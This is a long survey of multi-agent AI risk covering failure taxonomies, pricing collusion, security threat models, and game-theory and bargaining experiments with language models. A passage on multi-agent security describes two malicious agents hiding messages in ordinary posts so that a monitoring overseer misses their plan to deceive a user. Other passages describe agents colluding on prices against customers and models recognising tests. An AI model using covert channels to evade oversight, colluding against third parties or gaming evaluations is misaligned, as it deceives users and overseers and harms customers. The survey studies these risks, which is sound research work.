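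Suppose two stations can each charge a high or a low price, and a station that undercuts the other takes its customers. The payoffs can then form a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which charging high prices is cooperation and a price war is mutual defection.

The stations' interests partly coincide, because both prefer high prices to a price war. If only the stations mattered, the price war would be a conflict. But drivers pay for the high prices, so most people do not want the stations to cooperate, and joint high prices are collusion. The payoffs are the same under either description, so the label depends on a judgement about drivers, who are not in the payoff table.

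Several risk factors could help the programs reach high prices. Owners tend to keep software that earns more, which is a selection pressure. A program that instantly matches every price cut makes undercutting pointless, so it works as a commitment. If both stations use the same vendor's software, their decisions may be correlated, which the scheme treats as a network effect. All of this can happen without the owners intending it or the programs exchanging messages. Adaptation can also go wrong without helping the sellers, as in 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

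The type assigned to a failure matters because a remedy for one type can worsen another. Better communication and more trust can reduce miscoordination and conflict, but they make collusion between competing sellers easier. One of the few proposed remedies for collusion is to make sellers choose from a coarser set of prices.

### A taxonomy built from failed runs

Mert Cemri and colleagues built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025 by examining *traces*, which are records of what the agents in a system wrote and did. They looked for recurring faults in runs that did not achieve their task and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. System-design faults include repeating completed steps. Inter-agent misalignment includes acting on an ambiguous request without asking what it means. Verification faults include stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

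Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces to test whether people would apply the definitions in the same way. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of labels when chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. A value of 0.88 is high, but 15 traces are few for 14 failure modes, some of which are rare. For example, only 1.9% of the failures the team recorded were cases of an agent ignoring another agent's input.

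Inter-agent misalignment made up 32.3% of failures, including drifting away from the assigned task (7.4%) and failing to ask for clarification (6.8%). The other two-thirds or so were problems of design or verification, including approving a wrong result (9.1%) and stopping too early (6.2%).

These shares are useful to an engineer whose agents work as a team, but they are a poor guide to multi-agent risk in general. Under MAST, a run fails if the system does not achieve its intended task. A team that did its task by colluding against customers would therefore count as a success, as would one that completed a cyberattack on request. The low shares for some faults do not show that conflict or collusion is rare, because MAST does not measure either.

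A larger dataset suggests that small samples are enough to find the main types of task failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad and narrower category and, on average, 80.8% of the specific labels. Samples of 500 contained 95.4% of the labels. Sycophancy and poor information sharing were among the labels that took longest to appear. The test measures how quickly a sample recovers labels already in the full dataset, so it can't reveal a failure absent from all 3,211 runs.

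### Schemes organised by attacker, owner and scale

Hammond and colleagues list multi-agent security as one of seven risk factors. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a field of its own, covering threats that emerge or grow through interaction between agents, the defences against them, and the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination. The paper's central claim is that security is *non-compositional*, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

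They illustrate this with two malicious agents that use a message board monitored by an overseer. The agents hide messages in harmless-looking posts to coordinate on deceiving a human user, so the overseer can read every post without detecting the plan. If this is right, giving a monitor access to all communication is not enough to make a group of agents safe.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deliberately include threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that few people have yet observed. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) does the same in expanding a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. The paper describes the field as guided by "what is mathematically or physically possible" and not only by past incidents. Including such threats early gives defenders time to prepare while designs can still change, but defenders can't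 easily tell from a list of possible attacks which to prepare for first.

Reid and colleagues organise their August 2026 report for the Australian government around who governs the agents. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs its own system for processing claims. Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Each step introduces new failures and leaves an organisation less able to prevent them.

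This scheme is easier to apply than one based on objectives, because a company can usually find out who controls the other agents before it deploys its own, but it may never learn what those agents are optimising. Reid and colleagues also identify who can act on each risk. Their tiers correspond only loosely to the three failure modes. Miscoordination is the obvious danger when one owner gives all its agents the same goal, but those agents could also collude against the owner's monitoring system.

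Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, select risks by the scale of the harm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* covers risks that emerge from interactions between agents and could affect a large part of society. The harm may be sudden, like a blackout, or slow, like growing political polarisation.

Darius and colleagues drew some risks from earlier literature and developed others through two scenarios. One is set in an electricity grid with trading agents and includes herding, tacit collusion, chaotic prices and communication that the agents develop among themselves. The other is about how implicit social scoring could arise in social welfare. They acknowledge significant overlap with Hammond and colleagues, but say that they generalise many of the earlier risks and add new ones, such as risks from agents leaving a system. Scenarios are good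 for finding connections between risks, but they are not evidence of how likely an outcome such as a blackout is, because the researchers wrote them.

The AI Risk Repository, a general database of AI risks that MIT researchers compile from published classifications, added multi-agent risk as a separate category in 2025. The new category makes the subject easier for policymakers to find. The database collects risks that others have already proposed, so the addition does not independently confirm them.

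### Can people use the categories consistently?

Hammond and colleagues say that their risk factors are "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive". For example, a dispute might begin because one agent has private information, escalate through destabilising dynamics and continue because neither side can make a credible promise. This overlap does little harm in a checklist meant to avoid missing risks, but it is a serious problem when counting incidents by cause, because the totals depend on how many labels each incident receives.

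Hammond and colleagues offer no test of agreement like MAST's. One would help, because they classify the experiment that combined two models in two different ways. When they define emergent agency, they cite it as a mere accumulation of abilities, which does not count as emergence. In their later discussion of AI safety, they cite it as the simplest example of a capability that no individual agent has. Separate readers will probably disagree about such cases as well.

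Categories drawn from data also fit some failures poorly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three failures by groups of agents estimating probabilities. In one group, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, which fits the inter-agent category. In another, later agents failed to check weak evidence before committing to a confident answer, which is a verification fault. The third group settled on a midpoint between its members' views, and no single MAST mode described this well.

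Automated labelling adds more uncertainty. In an experiment in *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, several language models judging failures sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause, even with identical inputs and definitions. Many failed runs finish without an error message, so a judge has to infer the fault from the text. The high agreement among MAST's human annotators therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model will apply the labels reliably to thousands of runs.

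### Do they predict anything?

MAST's labels would be more useful if they helped predict which systems will fail, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* concludes that predicting failure modes from a system's design appears feasible, but it maps only three cases to the taxonomy in detail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that step repetition is a poor sign of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem.

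Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that the expert taxonomies by Hammond and colleagues and by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had anticipated the main features of three recent incidents in which groups of agents took part in cyberattacks. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues. The warnings did come before the incidents, but they were very broad. A warning that groups of agents might combine or collude to gain dangerous capabilities covers many possible events and gives no indication of which systems would do so or how often.

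Anderson's claims about how training methods affect the three failure modes are easier to test. Training agents to work as obedient members of a team may make them more willing to collude. Training them in competition may make them more exploitative and lead to conflict. If developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a shared task, agents may free-ride or claim credit for others' work. Researchers could check the direction of each predicted effect by training otherwise similar agents in different ways.

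### Which categories have tests

Some categories are much easier to test than others. Researchers can study conflict with social dilemmas such as games about shared resources, and miscoordination by pairing agents with unfamiliar partners. They have studied collusion by testing whether language models can hide messages from an overseer and whether pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

Tests of the risk factors are less developed. When Hammond and colleagues wrote, most research on destabilising dynamics used small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms. Agents that could really commit to a course of action were not yet widespread, so the group called for preliminary demonstrations of their risks and benefits. Proposed measures of emergent agency required a lot of computation and had not yet proved useful in practice. The best-tested categories are therefore not necessarily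 the most dangerous.

AI companies had done little to fill these gaps by August 2026. They describe their safety tests in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluations in these documents were Vending Bench Arena, a competitive business simulation, and some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### What came from games and what depends on language

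The framework of Hammond and colleagues comes largely from game theory. Its distinction between identical, partly shared and opposed objectives is the standard one between common-interest, mixed-motive and constant-sum games. Much of its account of destabilising dynamics draws on theory about learning algorithms. For example, Q-learning, the method behind the apple-harvesting experiment, reliably finds an optimal policy for a single agent under modest conditions, but it can cycle forever with several agents whose interests partly conflict. Neither the game theory nor the theory about learning algorithms requires agents that use language.

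The examples are much newer than the framework. Nine of the 13 case studies involve language models, and only one, on financial manipulation, centres on an agent trained for its task by reinforcement learning. The other three cover the German petrol market, the 2010 crash and Cold War automation.

Some of the risks depend on language models, or at least become much more serious with them. Agents can hide messages in ordinary prose only if they can write it. Malicious instructions can spread from one agent to the next because language models read instructions and data in the same form. Many agents may also fail together because companies build them on the same few models, whereas each agent in the apple game had its own small network. MAST depends on language even more heavily, since failures such as not asking for clarification can occur only between agents that converse.

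The remedies have been slower to carry over to language-model agents. Hammond and colleagues discuss opponent shaping and methods that let agents reward one another for cooperating, both developed with simple trained agents. In 2025, they saw no real transfer of either.

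## Experiments with repeated games and social dilemmas

In the simplest controlled experiments on language-model agents, researchers describe a textbook game in words and ask a model to choose an action. They then compare its choices with the recommendations of game theory or with what people do in the same position. The method is best suited to studying conflict, because a social dilemma has one clearly cooperative action and one clearly selfish one.

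Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) follow the usual procedure in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They turn a payoff table into a few sentences of rules and send these to two models, which each answer with one letter. They then add both choices and scores to the text and ask again, until the models have played ten rounds. They call the options F and J because a word like "cooperate" could influence the answer.

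Wording matters more for language-model agents than in reinforcement learning, where the agents in the apple game saw only an image. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two prompts with the same payoffs and the same instruction to maximise points. One names the Prisoner's Dilemma and offers "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other leaves out the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. The two prompts describe the same game in game theory, so any systematic difference in a model's choices comes from the wording.

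### When repetition makes cooperation pay

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In a repeated one, a player can punish a defection later. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability δ, and that both players use *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who keeps cooperating expects

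3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

When δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting 9. When δ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25. No threat is harsher than permanent defection, because the threatened player can always get at least 1 point per round by defecting too. So two players who care only about their own points cannot sustain cooperation in every round when δ is below 0.5.

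A model that cooperates equally often at 0.2 and at 0.8 is following a habit rather than responding to incentives. The habit may look good in a test, but another agent can exploit it. An experiment has to include values on both sides of the threshold to detect this, because steady cooperation at 0.7 and 0.9 fits the theory. Steady defection fits the theory at any value, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

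*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a control to separate the effect of an uncertain end from the effect of playing longer. Its prompts state a 0, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of another round, and it matches each chance with a game whose known length equals the expected number of rounds (1, 2 or 4).

A known end undermines cooperation. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect there. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models kept cooperating about 90% of the time through 15 rounds. This would contradict the theory if they had known the length, but the prompts gave only the current round number, so the cooperation could be rational. The first version of the paper described the set-up differently, with a random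 length and a known upper limit.

A model may also cooperate below the threshold because it expects its partner to make the same choice, so that it gets 3 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. It is therefore hard to separate habit from this kind of reasoning in experiments where a model plays itself, and partners that follow a fixed script make a better test.

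### Early results

Akata and colleagues tested five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4, from 2023, so their results describe older models. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected in the first round, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

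The players knew that the game had ten rounds, so constant defection was the equilibrium strategy, even though GPT-4's behaviour looks harsh. GPT-4 also played no differently when the researchers varied the chance of another round, whereas people often cooperate more when further rounds are likely. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 played out of habit, because it tended to defect, and defection is an equilibrium whatever the chance of another round.

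A clearer fault appeared in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to pick the same option but each has a different favourite. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a partner that alternated. When asked, it correctly predicted the partner's moves from the fifth round, but it began to take turns only once the researchers made it predict before each choice. When 195 people played with GPT-4, this prediction step raised their scores in Battle of the Sexes but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

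Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Because these opponents never react, defecting every time earns the most. Llama 3 came closest to this, cooperating less than 30% of the time unless the opponent always cooperated. Llama 2 switched to cooperating when the opponent cooperated in more than about two-thirds of rounds. The title's comparison with people is loose because the human results came from earlier published experiments, not from games against the same random opponents.

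They also checked whether the models understood the game by asking about its rules, history and scores, and the models answered most questions with 80–100% accuracy. Even so, when Llama 2's prompt held the full history, it learned to defect within about ten rounds against an opponent that always defected, then drifted back to full cooperation after round 50. With only the last ten rounds in the prompt, it kept defecting. The return to cooperation looked like forgiveness, but it was probably due at least in part to trouble with long prompts.

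Simple trained agents responded better to incentives than these early language models. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a study by Kasberger and colleagues on Q-learning, the method used in the apple-harvesting experiment. The chance of another round and the reward for cooperation affected Q-learning agents and people in similar ways. In an earlier version of that study, two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates and barely responded to either factor. A Q-learning agent learns from the payoffs of the game it is playing, while a language model starts with tendencies from its earlier training.

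### Newer models and the chance of another round

By 2026, some models did respond. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, called the options L and R, and avoided the usual language of the game. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. From the answers they worked out each model's strategy, which they could use to predict how it would fare against opponents it had never played.

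They then told the models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Cooperation could be an equilibrium at all four probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations as the end became more likely, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not change. Llama 3.3 had no need to change, because it used grim trigger, which was rational at all four probabilities. But Claude Sonnet 4 used a more forgiving strategy that stops being an equilibrium as soon as the game can end, so it should have adapted.

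When the prompt specified exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four models cooperated to the end, even though defecting in the last round pays more whatever the partner does. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, although the original prompt had already said that the final reward was the total number of points. These three models could evidently play selfishly, but did so only when the prompt made that goal explicit.

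Results for one model are also a poor guide to the next. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. The models behaved alike in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. The 1.5% is for Nano, a small model, so size may explain part of OpenAI's fall. Google's newest models cooperated until punishment was no longer possible and then defected, as a self-interested player would. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

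People also adjust to the model they face. Anwar and Georgalos paired 234 participants with either GPT-5.2 or another person in games with an 80% chance of another round. Without conversation, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds, and a single chat before play raised this to 84%. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games and rarely defected first.

### Which rules sustain cooperation

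GPT-5.2 behaves quite differently in games it plays only once than in repeated games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, with each model told to maximise its own points. Without further rules, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time.

They used four dilemmas. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, these were a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other may share the return, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. To each they added one of four kinds of rule:

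- Under *repetition*, the same players meet again with a probability of 80%.
- Under *reputation*, players change partners every round but see the new partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's past partners.
- Under *mediation*, players may let a third party choose for them, according to a published plan that depends on who else has delegated.
- Under *contracts*, players agree on payments to one another that depend on their actions.

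The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Added rule | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
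| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these rules if further rounds are likely enough, so the large differences between them come from how the models behave. Reputation did worst, and the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. This is worrying for open marketplaces, where agents will often deal with strangers. The figures after selection are encouraging, but by then the weaker models have largely disappeared from the population.

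Contracts did best partly because the experiment enforced them automatically. Companies would need a way to hold real agents to such payments. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents could use the same tools to collude, a risk that researchers examine directly in experiments with price-setting agents.

Under repetition, changing the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made no difference to cooperation. This doesn't show that the agents cooperated out of habit, because all the tested values were above the threshold at which self-interested players can sustain cooperation. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, that threshold is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. Under reputation, agents cooperated more when further play was less likely, the opposite of how a player who responds to incentives would behave.

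The comparison would have been hard to make with reinforcement learning, because it is unclear what would count as "the same agent" when the rules differ from those it was trained on.

### Stories with high stakes

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced bare payoffs with stories in *GT-HarmBench*. They started with 1,612 entries in the AI Risk Repository and had GPT-5.1 choose games that captured each risk, write a scenario for each, and grade the scenarios for realism and correct structure. After grading, 1,535 remained. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

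When 15 models played against copies of themselves, 61% of their choices were the best for the players' combined welfare. The average was 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 77% in Chicken, where mutual defection is catastrophic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5.

A model can fail this test by serving its own user well, because speeding up deployment gives the minister a better result whatever the rival does. The remaining 39% is therefore not a malfunction rate. Dafoe and colleagues made the same point in 2020, when they distinguished serving one person from reconciling several people. Failures in Stag Hunt, where the average was 57%, are easier to call mistakes, because both players do best by cooperating and neither can gain by defecting if the other cooperates.

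The stories had a large effect on the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed them and left only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91% of the time. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories reduced welfare-maximising choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points. These effects help explain why GPT-5.2 defected in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games but cooperated in 59% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. *CoopEval*'s instruction to maximise points probably contributed too.

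*GT-HarmBench* also tested adding descriptions of remedies to the prompts. A trusted mediator raised welfare-maximising choices by 31 points, while binding contracts raised them by only 3. The contract result is consistent with *CoopEval*, which tested a different kind of contract, a payment that the software carries out. The contracts in *GT-HarmBench* are descriptions of agreements that fix the players' actions. In Chicken, they raised crashes from 6% to 38%, as models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on.

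GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, judged their realism and was one of the tested models. Two people independently sorted 30 scenarios by game and agreed on 26. This supports the claim that the scenarios contain the intended games, but does not establish that they are realistic.

### Varying the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested for habit on both sides of a threshold. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, all players lose their remaining units with probability p.

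If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p), where p is the risk of losing everything. These payoffs are equal when p is 0.5, so a group that wants the highest expected payoff should contribute nothing below that risk and exactly 120 above it. At zero risk, contributing only lowers a player's payoff.

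The researchers chose models that companies might run in large numbers, one from each of five providers. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target but gave the player no goal. Another version used neutral wording and said that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player when copies of one model played together.

| Model | Zero risk, no stated goal | Zero risk, stated goal | 10% risk, stated goal | 90% risk, stated goal |
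|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Highest expected group payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Four of the five models paid to prevent a disaster even when its risk was zero. Neutral wording alone had little effect on this, but stating a goal nearly eliminated it in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Some of the apparent habit of paying was therefore a response to a prompt that did not specify a goal. Even with a goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk. A player who strongly dislikes risk might also pay 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, so the results at zero risk are better evidence of habit than the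 results at 10%. Human groups in the original experiment with this game were more sensitive to risk, with half reaching the target when the risk was 90% and none when it was 10%.

When asked separately which choice was worth more, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed almost the same. GPT-4 had shown a similar gap between its answers and its play in Battle of the Sexes.

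Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners and calculated the best response by checking every possible sequence of ten moves. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response happened to be the equal share. Some of the suboptimal play is excusable, since a player who does not know its partners may contribute early to find out how they behave. That reason does not apply to contributions made once the pool can no longer fail, yet with partners who always gave the maximum, Grok 4.20 contributed another 16.2 units on average after that point. The prompt did not show the running total, however, so arithmetic mistakes may account for some of this waste.

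### How well the objections of 2025 hold

The 2026 experiments came after a 2025 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation in which Tilli objected to toy settings, sensitivity to wording, familiar games, weak pursuit of goals and tests that models recognise.

The objection about weak goals has lost the most force. Tilli feared that researchers would mistake incompetent agents' cooperation for a sign of safety. In *CoopEval*, recent models told to maximise their points defected in one-shot games, and when they cooperated under the added rules, they mostly gave their own payoff as a reason. The fear is still justified for some cheaper models. Grok 4.20's groups reached the target in every game, so anyone who measured only success would think they cooperated excellently.

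Researchers now measure the effects of wording but have not eliminated them. Two rewordings of the collective-risk prompt barely changed the average contributions of four models, so these models no longer seem to react strongly to every change of phrase. The goals and stories given in a prompt still change the results greatly, so a cooperation rate describes a model together with its prompt. Some of this effect is reasonable, since people also act differently when told that only their own payoff counts.

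A model's familiarity with a standard game is harder to remove. Pal and colleagues did not name the game but kept its standard payoffs, which a model may recognise. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training text. The stories in *GT-HarmBench* are new, but people could identify the underlying game from the text alone, so a capable model probably can too.

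These settings still lack the realism that matters to funders. A minister's dilemma is more realistic than a payoff table, but the model makes only one choice between two options, with no tools and no chance to investigate. Larger simulations such as GovSim, in which several agents share a resource, relax some of these limits.

Only *GT-HarmBench* tested directly whether models noticed they were being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34% of cases, but this method could miss models that recognised a test without mentioning it. Games presented with little context are easy to recognise as tests, and in the collective-risk study, players whose prompt stated a goal were also told that they were in a paid experiment.

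### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli would instead measure separate properties of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation developed its list of these properties from a workshop at its 2025 summer retreat.

| Group | Examples of properties |
|---|---|
| Motives | Altruism, spite, the weight given to later rewards |
| Understanding itself and others | Predicting partners, judging whether to trust them, assumptions about strangers |
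| Communication and commitments | Keeping costly promises, persuasion, threats, deception |
| Norms | Following social rules, punishing those who break them, proposing institutions |
| Strategy | Pursuing goals, finding equilibria, resisting exploitation |

A test should separate capability from tendency. For example, an agent may be able to deceive without being inclined to. The list does not indicate which properties are desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and where it is used.

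Some of the 2026 experiments already come close to this approach. Asking a model for its move after every possible outcome reveals how forgiving it is and what it assumes about a stranger. Measuring its contributions at zero risk tests whether it pursues its stated goal, and pairing it with scripted partners shows whether it adjusts to others. The results also support Tilli's warning that poor strategy can distort measures of other properties. Many of Grok 4.20's large contributions, which might look like altruism, came when they could no longer help anyone.

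Predicting a group's behavior from its members' properties is harder. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target in the collective-risk game because each player paid exactly its share. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one player with Qwen3-235B, which usually paid nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to pay slightly more than necessary, could still reach the target with Qwen3-235B as a member.

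Population size also affected the results, although the properties of the individual models stayed the same. In simulations where agents copied others that earned more, selection favoured Qwen3-235B in a population of six. Qwen3-235B contributed less than its partners, so groups failed more often. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was 50% or 90%.

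## Experiments with negotiation and markets

Language matters much more in bargaining and trade than in most payoff-table games, where agents communicate only through their moves. A negotiating agent can bluff about what it would accept, threaten to walk away or propose terms that the experimenter did not list. In markets, agreements can also harm third parties, as when two sellers agree on a price and gain at their customers' expense.

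### What a bargaining test should measure

Suppose one agent sells a machine for a user whose cost is 40, and another agent buys for a user who values the machine at 100. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both users better off than no deal, and the deal creates a gain of 60 for them to divide. Neither agent knows the other's limit, so each has a reason to bluff. A buyer who claims to have only 50 may get a lower price or lose the deal.

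The agents can also discuss fast delivery, which would cost the seller 5 and is worth 20 to the buyer.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Price 95 | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Price 105 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Price 80 with fast delivery | 35 | 40 | 75 |

A benchmark that reports only how often agents reach a deal gives the last four outcomes the same score. It also counts bad deals as successes. If the buyer valued the machine at only 20, the right result would be no sale, even with fast delivery. The total gain shows that most of these deals missed the delivery option, but it is the same at a price of 70 as at 105, even though the buyer loses money at 105. The division of the gain shows that loss, but it doesn't distinguish an even split of 60 from an even split of 75.

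A benchmark should therefore report all three results. If the more capable agent always took 55 of the 60, the deal rate and the total would look fine, but users with weaker agents would get only 5.

### The first tests of language models

In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), Chan, Riché and Clifton tried to produce large numbers of cooperation tests by asking paid workers and a version of GPT-3 to write stories with the structure of particular games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and games about dividing money. The researchers rejected 34 of the 80 Prisoner's Dilemmas that people wrote, and many of the faulty ones described a different game, such as Chicken. Hired checkers rejected 264 of the 400 that GPT-3 wrote. When the researchers rechecked 20 of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, they disagreed with the checkers on 85% of them. Models have since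 become much better at this task, and GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios for *GT-HarmBench*.

Larger GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions tended to propose equal splits and advise people to reject stingy offers, which reflects norms of fairness more than bargaining skill. In the standard ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it, so the threat of rejection gives the second player some power. Chan and colleagues could not write convincing stories with that rule, so in their version the proposer kept its share even after a rejection. The models' choices were also nearly the same whether the players met once or endlessly. GPT-3's first advice was cooperative in 29 of 36 test conversations, and it often stuck to that advice after hearing that the other party was an enemy or could not be trusted.

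An agent like that may do well among cooperators and badly against anyone who takes advantage of it. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) tested both situations in *Welfare Diplomacy*, using a new version of Diplomacy, the board game that Cicero played. Standard Diplomacy has one winner, so players cannot all do better by cooperating. In the new version, each nation earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game lasts a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own points. A nation can earn more points by disarming, but this leaves it open to attack.

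Mukobi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the game with at least six players, it is an equilibrium for everyone to disarm in the first year, provided the game is not three years long and the other players can act together against any player that rearms. Players can also disarm in the last year, which requires less coordination but earns fewer points.

The main score was *Nash welfare*, the product of all the players' gains, which rewards both a large total and an even division. In the machine sale, it is 30 × 30 = 900 at a price of 70 and 55 × 5 = 275 at a price of 95. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 scored higher than players that moved at random. Most of the models reached high welfare by disarming together, but agents designed to exploit them could do so easily. A benchmark that measured only welfare would not have revealed this weakness, though its size is uncertain because the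 team ran only one exploitation game for each set of exploiters.

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, tried to improve agents' strategy with "workflows", fixed sequences of reasoning steps based on classic game theory. They tested these in games where players know all the payoffs and in a negotiation where some information is private. In one comparison, only one of the two negotiators used the workflow. The researchers also asked whether an agent should adopt the workflow at all. This question matters because a method that helps two agents when both use it may leave one open to exploitation when the other does not.

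Newer models can make agreements that change how they and their partners behave. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 much more after a single chat, and the models in *CoopEval* proposed and voted on contracts that raised cooperation. The same abilities are dangerous in a market, where agents may use them to collude on prices.

### How simple programs learned to keep prices high

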